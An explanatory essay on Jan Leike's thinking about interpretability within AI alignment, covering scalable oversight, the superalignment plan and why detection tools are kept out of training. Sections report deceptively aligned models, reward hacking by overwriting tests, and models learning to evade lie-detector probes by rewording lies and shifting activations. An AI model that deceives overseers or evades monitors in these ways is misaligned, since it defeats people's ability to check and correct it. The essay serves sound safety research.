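# Jan Leike on the role of interpretability in aligning AI

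## What is Leike's plan for aligning AI, and how did interpretability enter it?

Jan Leike is a machine-learning researcher who works on alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as the people responsible for it intend, including when they cannot check its work. He earned his doctorate under the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, did a short postdoc at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and spent four years at the AI laboratory DeepMind. In early 2021 he moved to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where he was head of alignment and, from July 2023, co-led the Superalignment team. He has worked at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, since May 2024.

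Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal activity and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of Leike's own work is instead about how people can train and supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Interpretability entered his plans as one way to check whether the training had worked.

### Where human feedback runs out

The standard way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Leike helped to develop. People compare several of a model's answers and pick the one they prefer. Their choices train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and the reward model then scores the first model's answers during further training. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu reported that people preferred InstructGPT, a model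 tuned this way, to an untuned model a hundred times its size. The tuning took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used in GPT-3's initial training.

RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in 2023 that they mostly could for ChatGPT's tasks at the time, but that this would change as systems took on harder work. His usual example is code, where someone who rates a long program will miss some of the bugs, and the model then learns from the ratings which bugs people miss. Such ratings are equally consistent with "don't write bugs" and "don't write bugs that humans find". In the worst case, the result is a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well when watched but pursues other aims when it is not. Such a model is hard to detect because, as Leike put it, it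 and an honest one "look exactly the same when we're looking".

One of his answers is scalable oversight, using AI to help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to evaluate alone. It rests on the claim that judging work is easier than producing it. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out takes far less effort than finding it. In the simplest version, a second model critiques the first model's output and a person reads both. OpenAI had tried this on summaries, and people who had the critiques found 50% more flaws on average.

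A critic model may detect flaws that it doesn't write down. Leike described a test for this to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP. Researchers train one copy of a model, the discriminator, to distinguish flawed code from sound code, and ask another copy, the critic, to describe the flaws. If the discriminator flags programs in which the critic describes no flaws, the model contains information that its critiques leave out. Leike calls this difference the discriminator-critique gap. He argued that the discriminator should be able to use any information in the model, because training can adjust every weight at once. If a single neuron encoded the answer (he added that real networks do not work this way), the number of examples needed to find it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The test therefore uses a model's internals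 without requiring researchers to understand them.

Filan was not fully persuaded, because critics trained on human approval might learn to write comments that only sound right, and a sorter trained on the same approval could have the same fault. Leike agreed this could happen and proposed measuring the problem by deliberately training a deceptively aligned model and checking whether the oversight flags it.

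His other approach on the training side is to study how a model trained on cases people can supervise generalises to cases they cannot. Small experiments can imitate this. Researchers can treat the questions a weak model answers correctly as the easy ones, train a model only on those, and test it on the rest. They can also have a weak model label the data for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising something cleverer than themselves.

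### The plan of July 2023

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, combined these ideas in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Leike told Wiblin that this included hardware still on order and could be used by any team working on the problem.

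Leike's plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good as human experts at alignment research and trusted to do it, and to run it on a very large scale. The AI, rather than its human developers, would work out how to align a superintelligence. Leike told Wiblin that he had no idea how to do that and that people alive today might never manage it. He reasoned that if human researchers can align the next generation of models, a system as able as those researchers can too, and its successors can carry on from there. He expected AI to take over the research task by task, and told Filan that the target was to automate 99% or 99.9% of tasks, which would multiply research output by ten, a hundred or a thousand.

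The team's job was to make the model's work trustworthy, since Leike thought models would become clever enough to do alignment research anyway. A model doing this research could recommend techniques that look sound but give it, or a later model, more power. Reviewers might not notice. Leike pointed out to Wiblin that human scientists have got away with fake research for decades.

The plan had three steps. First, the team would develop a training method that still works on tasks people struggle to evaluate, using scalable oversight and what it learned about generalisation. Second, it would validate the trained model. Third, it would test the whole process adversarially by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the checks catch them.

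Interpretability is part of the second step, in which OpenAI promised to "automate search for problematic behavior (robustness) and problematic internals (automated interpretability)". The robustness search tests what a model does under unusual or hostile inputs, and the interpretability search looks inside it. Leike told Filan that looking inside might, for example, reveal evidence that the model is "secretly plotting against us". He classes such a search as a validation method, a test of alignment kept out of training so that the model does not simply learn to pass it.

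Leike also wanted interpretability to be automated, because a large network has far too many parts for people to inspect by hand. He wanted a technique that worked at the level of single neurons and could still cover the entire model. He told Wiblin that once a method runs without people, a laboratory can use a lot of computing power to apply the method to its biggest model.

Researchers can use the third step to test the second. If they build a model with a hidden aim and their search of its internals does not find that aim, they know the search is not good enough.

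Filan questioned whether the plan could start at all. He argued that an AI able to plan, invent and reason about misalignment well enough to do this research may already be dangerous, so researchers would have to align it first, which would leave little for it to solve. Leike and his co-authors had conceded in 2022 that the least capable models able to help "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned". Leike replied to Filan that the order in which models acquire skills is an empirical matter. He said the AI could work on small, self-contained tasks that need no long-run goals, and the laboratory could compare its dangerous skills, such as copying its own weights elsewhere, with its useful ones.

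In a March 2022 essay, *An MVP for alignment*, quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leike also worried that a system close to the one he wanted could plausibly speed up AI in general more than it sped up alignment. When he later spoke to Filan, he argued that far fewer people work on alignment than on making AI more capable, so alignment gains more if automation helps both groups equally. That is a fair argument if the help is equal, but the essay had doubted that it would be.

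### How interpretability got there

Most of the plan's parts were already in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a paper Leike wrote at DeepMind with five co-authors. They proposed learning a reward model from a user's feedback and using it to train an agent. For tasks too hard to judge directly, they added a recursive version, in which each trained agent helps the user evaluate the next one.

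Near the end they asked how anyone would know whether this had succeeded, and gave five ways to build trust in an agent: careful design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification (a mathematical proof that a network has some stated property) and theoretical guarantees about learning algorithms. In the one paragraph on interpretability, they described deep networks as mostly black boxes but were hopeful because of early work by others. Some researchers had plotted agents' internal states or worked out what an agent attends to when it decides. Others had measured how sensitive a model is to human concepts or translated its activations into ordinary language. The authors also imagined "safety certificates", evidence that would persuade an outsider to trust a system, and suggested that interpretability results could serve as one.

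They chose to look specifically at the reward model, which in their set-up determines what the agent is trying to achieve. Anyone who understands the reward model therefore knows the agent's aim. And if judging is simpler than doing, the reward model ought to be easier to interpret than the agent. Leike still had this focus five years later, when he complained to Wiblin that "we know almost nothing" about what ChatGPT's reward model responds to.

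Interpretability also appears in the 2018 paper, in a different role. Leike and colleagues listed interpreting a new agent's internals among the ways another agent might help a user evaluate it. They considered neural network activations, like machine code and folded proteins, too complex for people to judge unaided. This interpretation would have informed the feedback that trains the new agent, whereas in 2023 Leike placed it among the tests that are not used in training.

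Between those dates, interpretability nearly disappeared from the plan. In August 2022, Leike, Schulman and Wu set out an approach with three pillars: training models with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research. They described the whole approach as engineering a training signal. Interpretability appears only under limitations, where it is listed first. OpenAI admitted that the approach "underemphasizes the importance of robustness and interpretability research" and that the company was underinvested in both, then invited specialists to apply for jobs. By then Chris Olah, who had led interpretability research at OpenAI, had left to co-found Anthropic, and most of that research at OpenAI had stopped.

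The authors also listed a more fundamental limitation, that the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal. They still thought a good signal would be necessary. But if the hardest parts did lie elsewhere, a plan that relied only on training would give researchers no way to find out what it had missed.

Eleven months later the two neglected areas, robustness and interpretability, made up the validation step. Leike told Filan that his colleagues at OpenAI had begun work on automated interpretability in 2022 and published a paper in 2023, in which one language model wrote explanations of the neurons in another. The technique suited the rest of the plan because it relied on AI assistance and could make use of a great deal of computing power.

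Interpretability became one part of the plan rather than the main approach. In a discussion of *Introducing Superalignment* on the forum LessWrong, someone replying on the project's behalf guessed that scalable oversight would "do a lot of the heavy lifting", and listed interpretability among the other core pieces, along with generalisation and adversarial testing. Leike himself described interpretability to Wiblin as a puzzle piece that "might be really important".

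### The Fast Grants

By the end of 2023 OpenAI was also paying outsiders to work on it. On 14 December, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, announced a $10 million grant programme in *Superalignment Fast Grants* (Aschenbrenner, 2023), with applications due by 18 February 2024. OpenAI's partner in the programme was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Five days before the announcement, Burns (2023) had mentioned more than $2 million in prizes in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and OpenAI then moved that money into the grants.

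In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI offered academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers grants of between $100,000 and $2 million. It also offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no prior experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. The call lists OpenAI as its author and Leike as one of eighteen contributors, so the wording is the company's and not necessarily his.

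In the call, OpenAI named three main research directions: weak-to-strong generalisation (the experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one), interpretability and scalable oversight. It followed these with a longer list that included honesty, robustness to hostile inputs, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. On interpretability, it asked how people can understand a model's internals and whether they could use that understanding to "build an AI lie detector".

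The second request is much narrower than the first. A lie detector would need to tell reliably whether a model is asserting something it internally represents as false, but it would not have to explain the whole network. Such a detector would bear directly on the problem Leike had described to Wiblin that summer, in which two models give the same answers whenever anyone is watching and differ only internally.

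## Why does he want interpretability to check models and not to train them?

Leike wants a laboratory with a working lie detector to run it only after training is over, rather than use it during training to penalise the model whenever the detector fires. He made this argument in both of his 2023 interviews, starting from the two models that behave the same under supervision. Developers can't distinguish them by observing more of their supervised behaviour, so they need another kind of evidence, and Leike thinks that training on that evidence would make it unreliable.

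### Keeping the test out of the training

Leike told Wiblin that alignment methods divide into training methods and validation methods, a split he took from ordinary machine learning. Machine learning developers hold back some of their data as a test, because a system can do well on its training data without learning anything that carries over to new cases. If test questions leak into the training data, the score is no longer a good measure of how the system handles new cases.

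If a team used scalable oversight to align a model and then checked the model with the same oversight, the check would miss whatever the oversight missed the first time. Leike would have the team search the model's internals for signs of deception or plotting, and fail the model if there were any. He ruled out penalising those signs in training until they disappeared, saying "you can't train against the interpretability tools". He expected that doing so would probably make the tools useless.

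Training adjusts a model's weights in whatever direction lowers the penalty. The penalty falls if the model gives up its plan, but it also falls if the model keeps the plan and encodes it in a form the tool does not recognise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is far more pessimistic than Leike, had made this point a year earlier in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He wrote that optimising against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

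Yudkowsky also raised an objection that applies even if nobody trains against the tool. He wrote that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not help anyone build a stronger system that isn't. Leike would accept that detecting misalignment doesn't fix it, but he puts a high value on detecting it. He told Wiblin that he worried much more about measuring how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned, since nobody would be keen to deploy a system they knew wanted to take over the world. He told Filan that he fears a case in which a company has a model that could earn a billion dollars a week and is "probably fine", but some experts are still worried and the tests are inconclusive. Each week of delay adds to the commercial pressure. A tool that could no longer tell aligned models from misaligned ones would leave a company in that position.

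### A worked example

In this invented example, a laboratory trains 100 models, of which 20 are deceptively aligned and 80 are aligned. Its interpretability tool flags 18 of the deceptive models and, by mistake, 4 of the aligned ones, and the laboratory discards every flagged model. Now suppose the laboratory had instead penalised the models during training whenever the tool flagged them, and the only effect was to reduce the number of deceptive models it caught from 18 to 4.

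| | Tool kept out of training | Tool used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models flagged, of 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Aligned models flagged, of 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Models that pass | 78 | 92 |
| Deceptive models among those that pass | 2 (2.6%) | 16 (17%) |

Without any tool, 20% of the models would be deceptive, so a tool that the laboratory has trained against barely improves on having none. The laboratory would not notice this, because the number of flagged models would fall from 22 to 8, as it would hope if the training had made its models honest.

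The assumption that the penalty changed nothing else is pessimistic, because the penalty might actually turn some deceptive models into aligned ones. But with the weakened tool, the number of deceptive models would have to fall from 20 to about 3 for a pass to be as reassuring as before. The dispute over training against these tools is therefore partly about how much deception the training removes and how much it hides.

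### Measuring what the tool misses

The figure of 2.6% also depends on the tool catching 18 of every 20 deceptive models. If it caught only 10, then 10 of the 86 models that passed would be deceptive, or 12%. A laboratory that has never measured the catch rate cannot know which figure applies to it. Leike told Wiblin that finding no plot inside a model is "some evidence" of alignment, provided the developers know that their techniques could have found one.

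Adversarial testing, the last step of the 2023 plan, is meant to supply that knowledge. Researchers can run their usual checks on a model deliberately trained to be deceptive, and can also compare its internals with those of a normally trained model. Leike told Filan that the aim is to detect the deceptive model, not to repair it.

Leike would not train such a model to do anything dangerous, like copying its own weights, in case it became good at it. The researchers would instead give it a harmless secret goal whose success is easy to measure, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing. Leike compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security who only has to get inside and shake your hand.

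The exercise also shows how hard it is for a model to lie convincingly. A model that lies occasionally and admits it when asked is not much of a threat. Leike wanted to know how many hints and how much guidance researchers would have to give a model before it could lie consistently enough to pass every check. If it needed a lot of help, ordinary training is less likely to produce such a model by accident.

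Deception that researchers plant in a model may differ from deception that arises unprompted, so a tool could easily find the first kind and still miss the second. Adversarial testing therefore measures only how often a tool catches the kinds of deception that somebody thought to build. The exercise Anthropic ran in 2025, with a model that had a hidden objective, has the same limit.

### Two training runs that check each other

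Leike told Filan that generalisation could be used for training or for validation, depending on how a laboratory sets it up. He suggested a cross-check in which scalable oversight and generalisation swap roles between two training runs, while interpretability is used only for validation. In one run, the laboratory trains a model with scalable oversight and checks it with generalisation methods and interpretability. In the other, it trains a model with generalisation methods and checks it with scalable oversight and interpretability. The two models can also check each other's answers, and researchers can look for important differences between them.

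Leike called these "two independent attempts at the problem". They would be less independent if both runs began from the same pretrained model, since a fault from pretraining could survive in both.

He returned to the idea in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post on his blog about his team's experiments with weak supervisors. He wrote that generalisation has a weakness as a training method, because at some point developers must trust it on tasks that nobody can evaluate. He called this a "leap of faith" and said he was not a fan. A model more capable than people would probably know when developers were taking the leap, and that would be a natural moment for it to turn on them.

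In the same post he treated interpretability as one of many consistency checks. A model's claims should be consistent with what researchers understand about its internals, its answers to rephrased versions of the same question, its critiques of its own work, and the laws of probability. A model that passes every check is either honest or "an incredibly consistent liar", and each added check raises the level of ability such a liar would need. Leike wanted to raise that level beyond the ability of the best existing models.

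How much another check adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the existing ones. The laboratory could add a second tool with the same error rates as the invented one. If the two tools' mistakes are independent, deceptive models make up about 0.3% of those that pass both. But if the second tool misses the same two deceptive models as the first, the laboratory gains nothing from it.

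Leike did not think interpretability and generalisation were interchangeable. Filan asked how they relate, since both are ways to establish what a model does in cases nobody has checked. Leike said he favoured generalisation for finding out what a model believes. A model that learns to be truthful on questions with known answers, such as who the first US president was, might also be truthful on questions that people cannot answer. He added that nobody had yet shown this to work.

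Looking for beliefs in the model's internals might be fundamentally harder, because a language model can imitate many kinds of people. A researcher who finds something that looks like a belief would not know whether it is the best the model can do or the opinion of a clever person the model is simulating. Filan suggested that the researcher would have to trace how the supposed belief causes the model's answers, and Leike agreed that it might take that and a lot more.

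Leike favoured interpretability for detecting lies. A tool that reads a model's internals is a natural way to search for signs of deception or a secret plot, and he thought it might be much harder to get the same information through generalisation. Filan suggested that this is because relying on generalisation means choosing which cases to train and test on, whereas interpretability might reveal a tendency to lie that only appears under conditions nobody thought to include.

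These two judgements seem to be in tension, because a lie detector would presumably need to identify the beliefs that Leike considers hard to find. Researchers avoid this problem by training a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish examples of honest and dishonest answers using the model's internal activations. This doesn't require knowing what the model believes, but the probe may respond to some feature of the examples that only happens to accompany lying.

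### Discarding models is selection too

If a laboratory discards every model that fails an interpretability check and trains another, it will eventually have one that passes. This also selects for passing, so it might seem to be a slower way of training against the tool. Leike told Filan that AI systems would not be "directly selected" on the validation tests, which does not rule out this kind of indirect selection.

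Matt MacDermott addressed this question in the Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025). He imagined a laboratory with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, each of which works 10% of the time, and a test that aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned models fail 90% of the time. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the laboratory picks ideas at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. More attempts do not lower this figure, because the laboratory picks each idea without regard to the test. If the laboratory instead trains against the test, and the test is easy to get around, nearly every model passes and a passing model's chance of being aligned stays at about 10%.

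MacDermott compared this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a sentence until one of them can will probably turn up a French speaker, but advertising the sentence and the prize on a poster will turn up someone who has looked up the translation.

Real laboratories fall somewhere between the two. Researchers who know which methods passed last time will try similar ones next rather than pick ideas at random, so their choices carry information about the test into training. MacDermott acknowledged this but replied that in ordinary machine learning such leakage does far less damage than training on the test.

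The chance that a model is aligned also has to be reasonably high before the test. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. If the ideas on the list tend to work or fail together, a laboratory could try them all and find none that works when alignment is hard. MacDermott's argument supports Leike's split only where some of the available methods work and the test is fairly good.

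*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same forum, questioned whether the distinction between checking models and training them is so clear. Almost everything in a model's training objective correlates somewhat with alignment, so developers are always training on imperfect measures of it. The reply argued that some measures are better held in reserve and others are better used in training. This weakens the case for a blanket ban on training on such measures, though developers still need some measure that they have not trained on.

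### Training against probes

In 2023 Leike predicted what would happen if developers trained against their interpretability tools. Researchers have since trained models against probes, and the models learned to evade the probes in some set-ups but not in others.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) created a setting that rewards lying as long as nobody notices. They assembled about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and used 5% of them to train a probe on the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Simulated raters then chose between the answers, and their choices were used for training. The raters preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time when the probe missed it and about 5% of the time when the probe caught it.

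The outcome depended heavily on what share of lies the probe caught. When models generated their own answers during training and each answer was scored, a probe that caught less than about 70% of lies led them to lie in more than 85% of their answers and get past the probe. With a probe that caught 95%, the model lied in 8% of its answers. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model also kept models honest, even when the probe caught only around 70% of lies. Models that learned only from fixed pairs of answers lied less than 25% of the time with probes of realistic accuracy. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the models being unable to try out different lies and see which ones got through.

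The probe remained somewhat useful even when models evaded it. In one case 93% of a model's answers were lies, and almost all of them scored just low enough to escape detection. Many still scored well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms. It may have helped that the probe read the activations of the original model and not those of the model in training, because training could then change the model's answers but not how the original model represented them.

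In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied what happens when a model can do both. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests grading its code. They penalised it whenever a probe detected cheating, and repeated the training ten times with the data in different orders. Most runs still ended in cheating, and the models finished slightly worse at programming than they had started.

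The models evaded the probe in two stages. They first found kinds of cheating that it already failed to detect. Later, once cheating was common, their activations shifted so that the probe scored the same text lower than it would have with the untrained model's activations. This is close to what Leike had predicted, and an ordinary penalty on the reward was enough to cause it.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real probes, even when the probes had been more accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a probe's mistakes because they follow a pattern, which random mistakes don't. This also matters for adversarial testing, because a tool's catch rate before developers train against it is a poor guide to its catch rate afterward.

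One kind of probe did stop the cheating. Wong and colleagues built it from the outputs of three earlier runs in which the model had learned this particular cheat. When they repeated those three runs with the probe in place, the model never started cheating, and its activations did not shift. When the data came in a new order, the probe again suppressed cheating, but the activations moved away from it about as far as they had from the ordinary probes. A developer looking only at behaviour would have called those runs a success, even though the probe had become less reliable as a check.

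The best case for training on internals comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward Google's Gemma-3-12B model for withdrawing or correcting claims it had made up. The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the text while the model was still writing, 13 from the corrections themselves and 10 from the trained model making fewer things up. Goodfire reported in its own summary of the work, also titled *Features as Rewards*, that the probe could still serve as a monitor afterwards.

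During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its score by rearranging its own activations. It could still evade the probes by changing its wording, since Cundy and Gleave's probe also read the original model and their models learned to word their lies differently. Anyone can find out whether training against invented facts has gone wrong by checking the facts with a web search, which is how the Goodfire team got the labels for its probes, but nobody has an equivalent way to check whether a model is deceptively aligned.

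Goodfire's broader plan to guide training with interpretability drew the objection Leike would have made. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, called the plan an apparent case of "The Most Forbidden Technique", on the grounds that optimisation pressure eventually degrades any tool developers apply it to. The post also noted that Goodfire's approach is structured differently from simply penalising bad thoughts, because it splits each training update into meaningful parts and chooses which to apply. The writer did not know whether that difference was enough.

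Cundy and Gleave recommended that developers who train with a lie detector anyway use one that catches more than 90% of lies, train on fixed pairs of answers, and strongly push the model towards a trusted, honest one. They also recommended keeping a separate monitor out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the lie detector.

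## Does he think alignment needs interpretability, and did he expect it in time?

Leike wanted a check on a model's internals that nobody had trained against, but he did not think alignment required one. He told Filan in 2023 that interpretability is "neither necessary, nor sufficient".

When he called interpretability "not necessary", he meant that there was a good chance of solving alignment from models' behaviour alone, without understanding their internals. He was a little more cautious with Wiblin, saying it was plausible that people could align a human-level AI alignment researcher well enough "with no interpretability at all". Under his plan, people need to align only that system, and he hoped to hand it interpretability research, among other problems. A laboratory could therefore start with poor interpretability tools and get better ones from its AI, if it had other reasons to trust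 the AI.

"Not sufficient" refers to superintelligence. Leike told Filan that even if researchers solved interpretability, he had no good story for how they would get from there to an aligned superintelligence. He told Wiblin that they could "fiddle with various dials", but that it wasn't clear this would work. He speculated that formal verification or learning algorithms with theoretical guarantees might give enough confidence in a superintelligence, but added that he did not know what was feasible.

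### The brain scanner

Wiblin was impressed that researchers had worked out how networks recognise a texture or keep track of a name, but he could not see how such small findings would together reveal a model's goals. Leike replied that any progress could help, and that it would be "insane" not to use the access researchers have to a network's internals. He calls this access a perfect brain scanner. Researchers can record the exact activation of every neuron each time the network runs, and they can set any value inside it and see what changes. Neuroscientists can do neither with a living brain, and Leike wondered why more of them had not switched to studying neural networks.

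Leike expected that interpreting even a perfect recording would be very hard. Training pushes a network to compute efficiently, whether or not people can follow the computation, so there is no prior reason to expect it to use human concepts. He assumed that it would still contain some of them, because they are useful for understanding the world, and he most wanted a way to find deception and lying automatically. Researchers can't just look for a deception neuron, because a single neuron responds to many concepts and the network spreads each concept over many neurons. Filan asked whether the remaining work was to find a better unit than the neuron or to cover whole models. Leike thought both were needed and that finding the unit could well be much harder.

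He also told Filan that interpretability had no "slam dunk" results on language models yet. Filan suggested two candidates, a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence and induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Leike said he didn't mean to diminish such work, but he wanted researchers to take a reward model the size of GPT-4, or the largest they had, and learn something about it that nobody knew before, ideally that it rewarded behaviour its developers did not want. He thought this was doable.

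Finding a hidden flaw in a reward model is a harder test of interpretability than finding another circuit, because it means discovering something developers didn't know and could act on. A grammar circuit explains an ability that anyone can already see in the model's answers. Leike judged earlier successes in a similar way, telling Wiblin that interpretability of image models had been impressive but that nobody could point to a safety benefit that followed directly from it.

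### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

Leike himself bet on automation. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023), which he co-authored, his team used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes how the OpenAI team produced the explanations. They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of training text through GPT-2 XL (a token is a word or part of one) and recorded how strongly every neuron responded to every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts that contained its strongest responses. They showed GPT-4 these excerpts and the recorded responses, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to.

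To test the description on new text, GPT-4 used it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token, without seeing the real activations. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations (*Explainability for Large Language Models*, 2023). For example, if the description were "words related to Canada", GPT-4 would predict a strong response to "Ottawa" and a weak one to "teapot". The score is close to 1 if the neuron responds as predicted, and close to 0 if its activity is unrelated to the prediction.

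The team did this for all of the model's neurons, about 300,000, and more than 1,000 received high-scoring explanations. Leike told Wiblin that the explanations were on average "not very good", though some were interesting, and one identified a neuron that responds to Canada. He attributed the poor results to the difficulty of the task, since most neurons don't do anything a person could easily describe. The method also gave GPT-4 only five excerpts for each neuron. These were extreme cases and contained just 320 of the 3.84 million tokens the team recorded. If a neuron has several roles, the excerpts may reveal only one of them.

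Leike was more excited by the scoring than by the explanations, because a team that can score its results automatically can work on improving them. When his colleagues had GPT-4 criticise and revise its explanations, for example, the scores went up. They could in theory have run the method on GPT-4 itself, but he thought the explanations were too poor to justify the cost. He said a version that worked really well would be "a complete game changer".

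But he did not fully trust the score, which a model produces as a stand-in for a person's judgement of the explanation. When Wiblin asked what kept him awake at night, Leike gave the score as an example of his worry about measuring the wrong thing. He doubted that a team that simply optimised the score would get what it was looking for.

Leike also pointed out to Filan that the Canada result was only a correlation. He said that to go further, researchers should write new passages about Canada and check that the neuron fires, write passages on similar subjects and check that it doesn't, and edit Canada out of a text to see whether the neuron stops firing. These checks would show what makes the neuron fire, but not whether its firing affects anything the model does.

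Huang, Geiger and colleagues, at Stanford and elsewhere, soon tested the explanations on both counts in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They first checked whether a neuron fires on all the text that refers to the concept in its explanation, and on no other text. They then intervened on the neuron to check whether the model uses it to handle that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy". This is a serious problem for using such labels in a safety check, because a neuron that merely tends to fire alongside deception could fail to fire when a model deceives someone in a new setting.

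Huang and colleagues questioned whether neurons are the best level at which to explain a model, and whether ordinary language is suited to the explanations. Leike had already conceded the point about neurons. The experiment supports his view that AI can do this kind of work on every part of a model, but it gave him little reason to expect reliable explanations soon.

### What he expected by mid-2027

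The Superalignment team's four years were due to end in mid-2027. Leike told Filan that he wanted the team to have, after two years, techniques good enough to make it confident in an automated alignment researcher. After three years, the researcher itself should be mostly finished, if models were capable enough by then. He gave no separate date for interpretability.

Filan asked what would happen if the models arrived on schedule but interpretability or scalable oversight turned out harder than hoped. Leike said that OpenAI would have to tell the public it had missed its goal, then find more time or change its approach, depending on the state of the world. He called this "a pretty high-level answer". He was more specific when Wiblin asked about a similar case, in which capabilities had run ahead of alignment. He said the team would publish everything it had tried so that outsiders could reach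 the same conclusion, and the leading laboratories would have to get together and either put more resources into alignment or slow down. His fallback was therefore to persuade people, and he had no alternative technique ready.

He nevertheless told Filan he was 85% confident that "some version of the plan" would succeed at aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. That estimate had no deadline. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the team a 15% chance of success within the four years, and Leike said the four-year question could be much harder.

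The 85% was not a forecast for interpretability either. Leike gave Filan five reasons for his optimism, and four did not involve interpretability: language models already know a lot about what people value and RLHF had worked far better than he expected; the target, a human-level system, is modest; judging work is easier than doing it; and he was convinced that language models would become good at research. Interpretability came up only under the remaining reason, that researchers can measure their progress, where his example was the neuron score. He had become more confident in the plan while interpretability, by his own account, had produced no decisive result.

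### Can behaviour alone show that a model is aligned?

Leike's claim that interpretability is unnecessary fits poorly with the fact that he worries more about measuring alignment than about improving it. A model could be aligned without anyone understanding its internals, but Leike told Wiblin that he wanted to be confident it was aligned, and that independent experts and auditors would have to be convinced as well as his own team. If an honest model and a deceptive one behave identically whenever people are watching, it is hard to see how observing more behaviour would tell them apart.

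He had other validation methods in mind, such as cross-checks based on generalisation. But he said that approach was unproven and probably weak against a secret plot, the failure he most wanted to rule out.

His claim that interpretability is "not necessary" is easier to defend for the roughly human-level system he proposed to build. Such a model might lie badly enough to be caught under questioning, in which case a laboratory could do without checking its internals. The same may not be true of a more capable successor, so his claim depends on behavioural tests continuing to work until an automated researcher can supply something better.

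### Amodei, Nanda and Hubinger

Leike's current employer, Anthropic, places far more weight on interpretability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that it was "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work. He argued that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model would hide its deceit. He wrote that testing a model by talking to it is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, in that the answers may be informative but nobody should rely on them.

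Like Leike, Amodei compares interpretability to a brain scan. He wants the most advanced models to get a check-up that would be highly likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, and many other flaws. Developers would use it alongside their training methods, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. He also agrees with Leike that partial progress is worth having, since each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems.

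Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Its researchers had so far found more than 30 million features, combinations of neurons that match recognisable concepts, in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei wrote that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case they had found at most 3%.

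He therefore wanted more time, and argued that export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of a year or two over China, part of which it could use to get interpretability ready. Leike's plan had instead dealt with the shortage of time by using AI to do the research faster.

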